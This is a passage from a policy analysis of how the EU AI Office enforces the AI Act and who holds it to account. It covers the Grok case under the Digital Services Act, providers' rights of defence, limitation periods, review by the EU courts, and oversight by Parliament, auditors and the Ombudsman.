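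The AI Office has an even shorter record. It sent its first requests quickly, but 102 days passed before the 4 December report that proceedings might follow. In July, Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. By her estimate, the AI Office has until early February 2027 to show what it does after a company replies to a request.

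### Grok under two laws

The Commission can open a case much faster when the harm is public. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to turn photos of real women into sexualised images, and some of the images showed children. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and 18 days later it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act.

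The case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them to its platform in the EU. The Commission also extended its 2023 case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommendation system.

The AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models in January, so the Commission instead used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law covers Grok as a feature of X but not the separate Grok app. It also let the Commission order X to preserve documents, an order the Commission still can't give a model provider under the AI Act.

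Lawmakers later used the 2026 amendment to ban systems that make non-consensual intimate images. If the same thing happened now, the Commission could examine X's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, while its AI Office could examine under the AI Act whether Grok had reasonable safeguards against such images. The AI Office could also act on the separate app, because xAI makes both the app and the model behind it.

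The Digital Services Act doesn't cover the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, because a model in a lab's test environment isn't part of a platform. The AI Office has to rely on the AI Act for those and persuade a court that the testing exemption doesn't apply.

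## Holding the regulator to account

The AI Office can prepare a fine of hundreds of millions of euros or an order that takes a model off the market, so its mistakes can be expensive. It can also do harm by failing to act against a dangerous model. A company it accuses can defend itself and then go to court. The European Parliament, national governments, auditors and the Ombudsman can question how the office works. People who want the office to act against a company have much weaker rights.

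### How a company defends itself

Suppose the European Commission opens proceedings against the provider whose model turned out to be good at cyberattacks, and on 1 September 2027 sends it *preliminary findings*, which explain what the Commission thinks the provider did wrong. Under the Commission's procedural regulation, the provider must get at least 21 days to reply, so its deadline can't be earlier than 22 September. The Commission can extend the deadline on request, and can ignore anything that arrives late.

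The provider has to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. That is room for more than 35,000 words, and annexes that only contain evidence don't count toward the limit.

Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. Its own staff get the documents cited in the findings, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider must name in advance, can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they can't tell the provider what the hidden parts contain. Internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel stay closed to everyone, so a provider may never see the alert that started its case unless the Commission needs it to prove the infringement.

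This arrangement disadvantages an AI developer more than a cartel member, because the people who understand a model best usually work for its developer. Suppose the file contains a customer's logs of an attack, and the outside expert notices that the attackers may have used a different model for the decisive step. The developer's engineers could check this quickly, but they have only the redacted logs. The expert has one week after receiving access to request a version the engineers can read, and the Commission may agree only if that version is indispensable to the defence.

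The 21 days also run regardless of when the outside advisers get access to the file. If they got access on 8 September, they could ask for more disclosure until 15 September, leaving the provider a week to use whatever it received. In competition cases, the reply period normally starts once the company has had access to the main documents. The AI Office could adopt the same practice without changing the regulation.

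Companies that supplied documents must identify any business secrets in them and justify each claim if the Commission asks. If they don't, the Commission can treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object before disclosure.

The Commission then issues a decision that either imposes a fine or closes the proceedings. Reasons for reopening a closed case include broken commitments and a significant change in the model's systemic risk.

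An order to restrict or withdraw a model follows different rules. According to Springlex's copy of the law, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), model providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. They must be told the reasons for the order and how to challenge it, and they get at least 10 working days to respond unless the case is urgent. So a provider may get about two weeks to oppose a ban and at least three to oppose a fine, although the ban could cost it far more.

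The same 10-day rule applies to AI systems, which the procedural regulation doesn't cover. Article 75d guarantees the company access to the file on terms it negotiates with the AI Office, and the office sets the terms if they can't agree. The preliminary findings also cover the planned measures, so the company can argue about the remedy as well as the accusation.

### No oral hearing

A company accused of breaking EU competition law can demand an oral hearing. A hearing officer from outside the investigating team chairs it, settles disputes about deadlines and access to the file, and reports on whether the procedure was fair. National competition authorities can attend and ask questions.

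The procedural regulation for AI models provides for neither an oral hearing nor a hearing officer. If a provider thinks the AI Office is withholding a document unfairly, it has to complain to the Commission, which is also bringing the case against it. EU law doesn't generally require an oral hearing, and the Commission also relies on written replies under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

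CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) criticised the tight procedure. The industry association wanted at least four weeks for a reply and up to two months in complex cases, as in competition law. It also asked for exceptions to the page limit and more time to object to disclosure. The Commission added a week to the reply period in its draft, but kept the page limit and the one-week objection period.

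The page limit is generous enough for most cases, but the complaint about the time to reply is stronger. In the case against X, 511 days passed between the preliminary findings and the decision. Giving X eight weeks to reply instead of three would have added 35 days, or about 7%. That is a small delay, which weakens the usual answer that AI changes quickly and a regulator can't spend years on procedure. If a model is too dangerous to leave unrestricted for those five weeks, the Commission can restrict it without waiting for the fine.

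Shortcuts can also cause delays later. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had kept poor records of meetings and hadn't let the company comment on a change in the case. The same year, the court rejected part of the Commission's case about Google's Android system. One reason was that the Commission had refused Google a hearing on an important economic test.

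A short hearing would be especially useful in disputes about model evaluations. The provider's engineers could ask the evaluators how they set up a test, and the evaluators could ask why the provider's own test gave a lower score. The Commission already employs hearing officers for competition cases and could give them this task too.

### How long the Commission has

The Commission can fine a model provider within five years of the breach. If the breach continues or the provider repeats it, the five years start when the breach ends. Every investigative step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, starts a new five-year period. The total can't exceed ten years, but time the EU courts spend reviewing a Commission decision doesn't count.

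In this example, a provider corrects a faulty risk assessment on 1 March 2027, which ends the breach. The dates could shift by a few days because periods start on the next working day.

| Date | Event | Last date for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The breach ends | 1 March 2032 |
| 1 October 2028 | The Commission requests information | 1 October 2033 |
| 15 January 2031 | It requests access to the model | 15 January 2036 |
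| 1 June 2034 | It opens proceedings | 1 March 2037, because of the ten-year limit |
| 1 February 2035 | It imposes a fine, and the provider immediately goes to court | The clock stops |
| 1 February 2038 | The court annuls the fine | 1 March 2040 |

The Commission could therefore impose a second fine 13 years after the breach ended. By then nobody would be using the model, and contract staff, who can stay at the AI Office for six years at most, would have left.

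CCIA Europe wanted a closed list of the steps that affect the limitation period, and wanted those steps to pause the period instead of restarting it. It also wanted an absolute maximum length. The Commission accepted none of this. The Commission's rules aren't unusual, since they closely resemble those in competition law, but they put very little pressure on it to act quickly. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic have already restarted the limitation period for any punishable conduct they concern.

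For AI systems, the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the EU also sets a five-year limit, but leaves it to a later implementing act to specify which steps restart that period. In both cases, the regulator has another five years to collect a fine once the decision is final.

### Review by the EU courts

A company has two months and ten days to challenge a decision before the General Court, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The company normally has to wait for the final decision, because preliminary findings don't change its legal position. Going to court doesn't suspend the decision, so a provider that must withdraw its model has to ask separately for a suspension and show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm.

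EU judges check whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure, interpreted the law correctly and got the facts right. They don't defer to the Commission on legal questions, such as whether the AI Act covers tests before a model's release.

On complex technical questions, the courts usually intervene only if the Commission made a *manifest error*. They check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion, but they don't repeat the analysis. In the cyberattack case, the court might ask whether the evaluators used the version that customers had, how many attempts they made, and why they dismissed the provider's results, but it wouldn't test the model itself. The courts have not yet applied this standard to an AI model, and judges without technical staff may find it hard to tell a reasonable choice of test from a bad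 one.

The court reviews fines more fully. It can substitute its own judgment for the Commission's and change the amount, for models as well as systems. In the Android case, it reduced the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.

| Case | Commission decision | General Court's first judgment | End of the dispute over that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, computer chips | May 2009 | June 2014 | October 2024 |
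| Google, shopping search | June 2017 | November 2021 | September 2024 |
| Qualcomm, phone chips | January 2018 | June 2022 | 2022, without an appeal |
| ByteDance, status under the Digital Markets Act | September 2023 | July 2024 | Appeal followed |

Intel's dispute took more than 15 years because the Court of Justice sent the case back, and the General Court then found the Commission's economic analysis incomplete. Google's took just over seven. If the Commission fined OpenAI in December 2028 and the courts took as long as they did with Google, the final judgment would come in February 2036. The ByteDance case was much faster because it concerned a narrow question and the court used its expedited procedure. A dispute about the AI Act's testing exemption might suit the same procedure, but one about whether a model's safeguards were adequate probably wouldn't.

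### Parliament, governments and auditors

The European Parliament can question commissioners, hold hearings and withhold approval of the Commission's accounts. It can also dismiss the whole Commission, though it is unlikely to do so over one AI case. Dismissal requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members of Parliament.

Parliament has more precise control over changes to the rules. If the Commission uses a delegated act to raise the compute threshold for systemic risk, either Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. But neither can veto an implementing act like the procedural regulation, on which a committee of member-state representatives gave its opinion. Parliament also can't order the Commission to open a case or stop it from closing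 one.

Member states follow the AI Office's work through the AI Board. The Board can issue opinions and is told about fines on model providers, but it can't block those fines. The AI Office also runs the Board's secretariat, so it helps organise the work of the people who are supposed to watch it. A government that objects to a decision can do more by challenging it in court, and it doesn't have to show that the decision affects it directly.

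Auditors have not yet examined how the AI Office enforces the AI Act. The European Court of Auditors' *2026+ Work Programme* lists 73 reports for 2026 and 2027. One is about whether EU spending on supercomputers and data centres helps the European AI industry, but none is about enforcing the Act. The European Commission's *Annual report to the Discharge Authority on internal audits* (2026) covers 29 audits from 2025, none about the AI Office. The lack of an audit is understandable for 2025, when the office had no enforcement powers over models, but it would be a serious omission by 2028.

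The auditors' 2026 programme includes a report on whether the European Central Bank has adequate strategies for supervising banks and uses its tools consistently. The auditors could assess the AI Office on the same points without judging whether a particular model was dangerous.

The AI Act also requires regular reviews by the Commission itself. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It published a report on this in 2026, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026) on the Portuguese government's digital portal. The review of the AI Office's powers and resources, due by August 2028, matters more for accountability. An outside evaluator should write at least part of that review, because the Commission has an interest in concluding that it needs more staff and in not admitting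 that it mishandled a case.

### The Ombudsman and access to documents

The European Ombudsman can investigate bad administration but can't overturn a decision. One inquiry in 2026 concerned the Code of Practice. The AI Act requires model providers to document how much energy their models use, but the Code allows exceptions if some data is missing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained that these exceptions broke the law.

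The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only accept or reject the Code as a whole. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked it to justify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October with an appeal to the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The inquiry made the Commission answer questions about a document that the AI Office uses every day, but it couldn't remove the exception.

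A case about X may matter more for AI companies. A journalist asked the Commission for X's 2023 risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused even to consider releasing parts of it, citing X's commercial interests, an open investigation and an independent audit, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. Anjinho objected to this general presumption of secrecy and confirmed a finding of maladministration in May 2026, 20 months after the inquiry opened, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

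The AI Office receives similar documents, such as safety frameworks and model reports. Some of their contents should stay secret, since a detailed account of how testers got around a safeguard could help an attacker. But a company's explanation of which risks it considers acceptable is much less sensitive. When the office receives requests for these documents, it should review them section by section. It could save time by asking providers for a public version when they submit the report.

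The European Ombudsman reports that EU institutions accepted 89% of the solutions it proposed during inquiries in 2025. This is encouraging, but the figure covers all kinds of complaints, and many are easier to settle than one about a politically sensitive investigation.

### Making the regulator act

The right to complain depends on whether the problem is in a model or a system. For models, Article 89 gives this right to downstream providers, who build on someone else's model. They can complain about missing documentation, poor security or any other breach of a model provider's duties. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks them for their identity, an explanation of the alleged breach and, where possible, evidence. It promises to examine complaints and to tell complainants if theirs are ineligible, but gives no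 deadline for a decision.

Anyone can complain about an AI system. A job applicant who thinks a lab's hiring tool broke the rules, for example, doesn't have to prove personal harm. But according to Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), the regulator only has to ensure that complaints are "taken into account". The AI Office may investigate after a complaint about a system in its remit, but it doesn't have to.

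These rules leave out many of the people a model can harm. Article 89 gives only downstream providers a formal right to complain. That excludes a novelist who believes a lab trained its model on pirated books and a hospital whose network somebody attacked with the model's help, though both can write to the AI Office. Even a downstream provider may hesitate to complain, because it depends on the model's developer and can't complain anonymously.

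Employees are often better informed. The Commission runs a separate anonymous reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer, and EU law protects whistleblowers against retaliation. That protection would probably do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

If the AI Office does nothing, a complainant has few options. Under the EU treaties, they can sue the Commission for *failure to act*, but they must first call on it to act and wait two months. They can win only if the Commission had a duty to adopt a particular measure addressed to them. A letter explaining why the Commission won't investigate usually ends such a case. The complainant could challenge the letter, but a court might decide that Article 89 gives no right to a decision and that there is nothing to annul.

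Other EU laws are more generous to complainants. In competition cases, a formal complainant can get a reasoned rejection and challenge it in court. Under the GDPR, people can sue a data protection authority that doesn't update them on their complaint within three months. Under the AI Act, only national authorities have a comparable right to an answer, which is due within four months and covers only AI systems. If the AI Office missed that deadline, the authority's government would have a fairly clear case against it for failure to act.

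The procedural regulation gives downstream providers one useful right, which is to comment before the Commission closes a case if their complaint led to the proceedings. CCIA Europe wanted to let the Commission decide whether to hear them. The right is worth keeping because a downstream provider may know that a promised fix doesn't work, but it doesn't help if the Commission never opens proceedings.

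Lawmakers could give downstream providers the same right to an answer that national authorities have. They could also let consumer groups and other representative organisations complain about models on behalf of the people affected. That would add to the office's workload, but much less than giving every user of a popular chatbot a separate right.

National governments can also cause delays, for instance by not naming their AI authorities. Anyone can complain to the Commission about a suspected breach of EU law by a member state. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission's handling of infringement complaints* (2026) announced an inquiry on 3 December into how the Commission handles such complaints. Its results could affect complaints about missing AI authorities, although the inquiry isn't specific to AI.

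### Which decisions the public can read

For AI systems, the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and penalties as well as on commitments. Read literally, Article 75d also covers decisions to close a case without finding a breach, so outsiders could see why the office closed the case.

The Commission doesn't have to publish its decisions about models, even when it imposes a fine. The procedural regulation lets it ask companies to mark the business secrets in a decision, which suggests it expects to publish some. If it fined a lab once over its chatbot and once over the model inside, it would have to publish only the first decision. The second would probably matter to more companies, since many products can depend on the same model.

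The Commission could fix this without a new law by promising to publish fines and case closures concerning models too, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A case closure can be as informative as a fine, because other providers can learn from it what the Commission considers good enough.

### Control without paralysis

Some political control over a regulator is legitimate. Parliament should be able to ask why the AI Office has so few technical staff or why it concentrates on copyright. But if a commissioner privately asks officials to delay a fine until a trade deal is signed, the company's treatment depends on something unrelated to its conduct. An independent agency would make such interference harder. Even if the AI Office stays within the Commission, officials could record every contact from politicians, foreign governments and lobbyists about an open case,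 and publish the list when the case ends.

More oversight isn't always better, because each inquiry, audit and parliamentary question takes up staff time. A team of about 40 can't write a long report for every body that asks, but a yearly report with standard figures could answer many of their questions at once. The Digital Services Act already requires national regulators to publish annual reports that include the number of complaints they received.

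Those figures should cover unfinished work, because the number of fines alone is a poor measure of how well a regulator is working. Suppose two regulators each send 30 requests for information and impose no fines in the first year. One closes 20 cases with published reasons, gets six companies to improve their safeguards and opens proceedings against four. The other still has 28 replies "under assessment". The first is working normally, while the second may be short of staff, afraid of a lawsuit or under political pressure.

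Court results also need careful interpretation. A regulator that loses most of its cases is probably careless, but a perfect record may mean that it avoids difficult ones. The AI Office will have to test unclear parts of the Act, such as the exemption for research, and should expect to lose some of those disputes. Parliament and the auditors should worry more about a ruling that the office ignored evidence or denied a company a fair hearing than about one that rejects its reasonable reading of the law.
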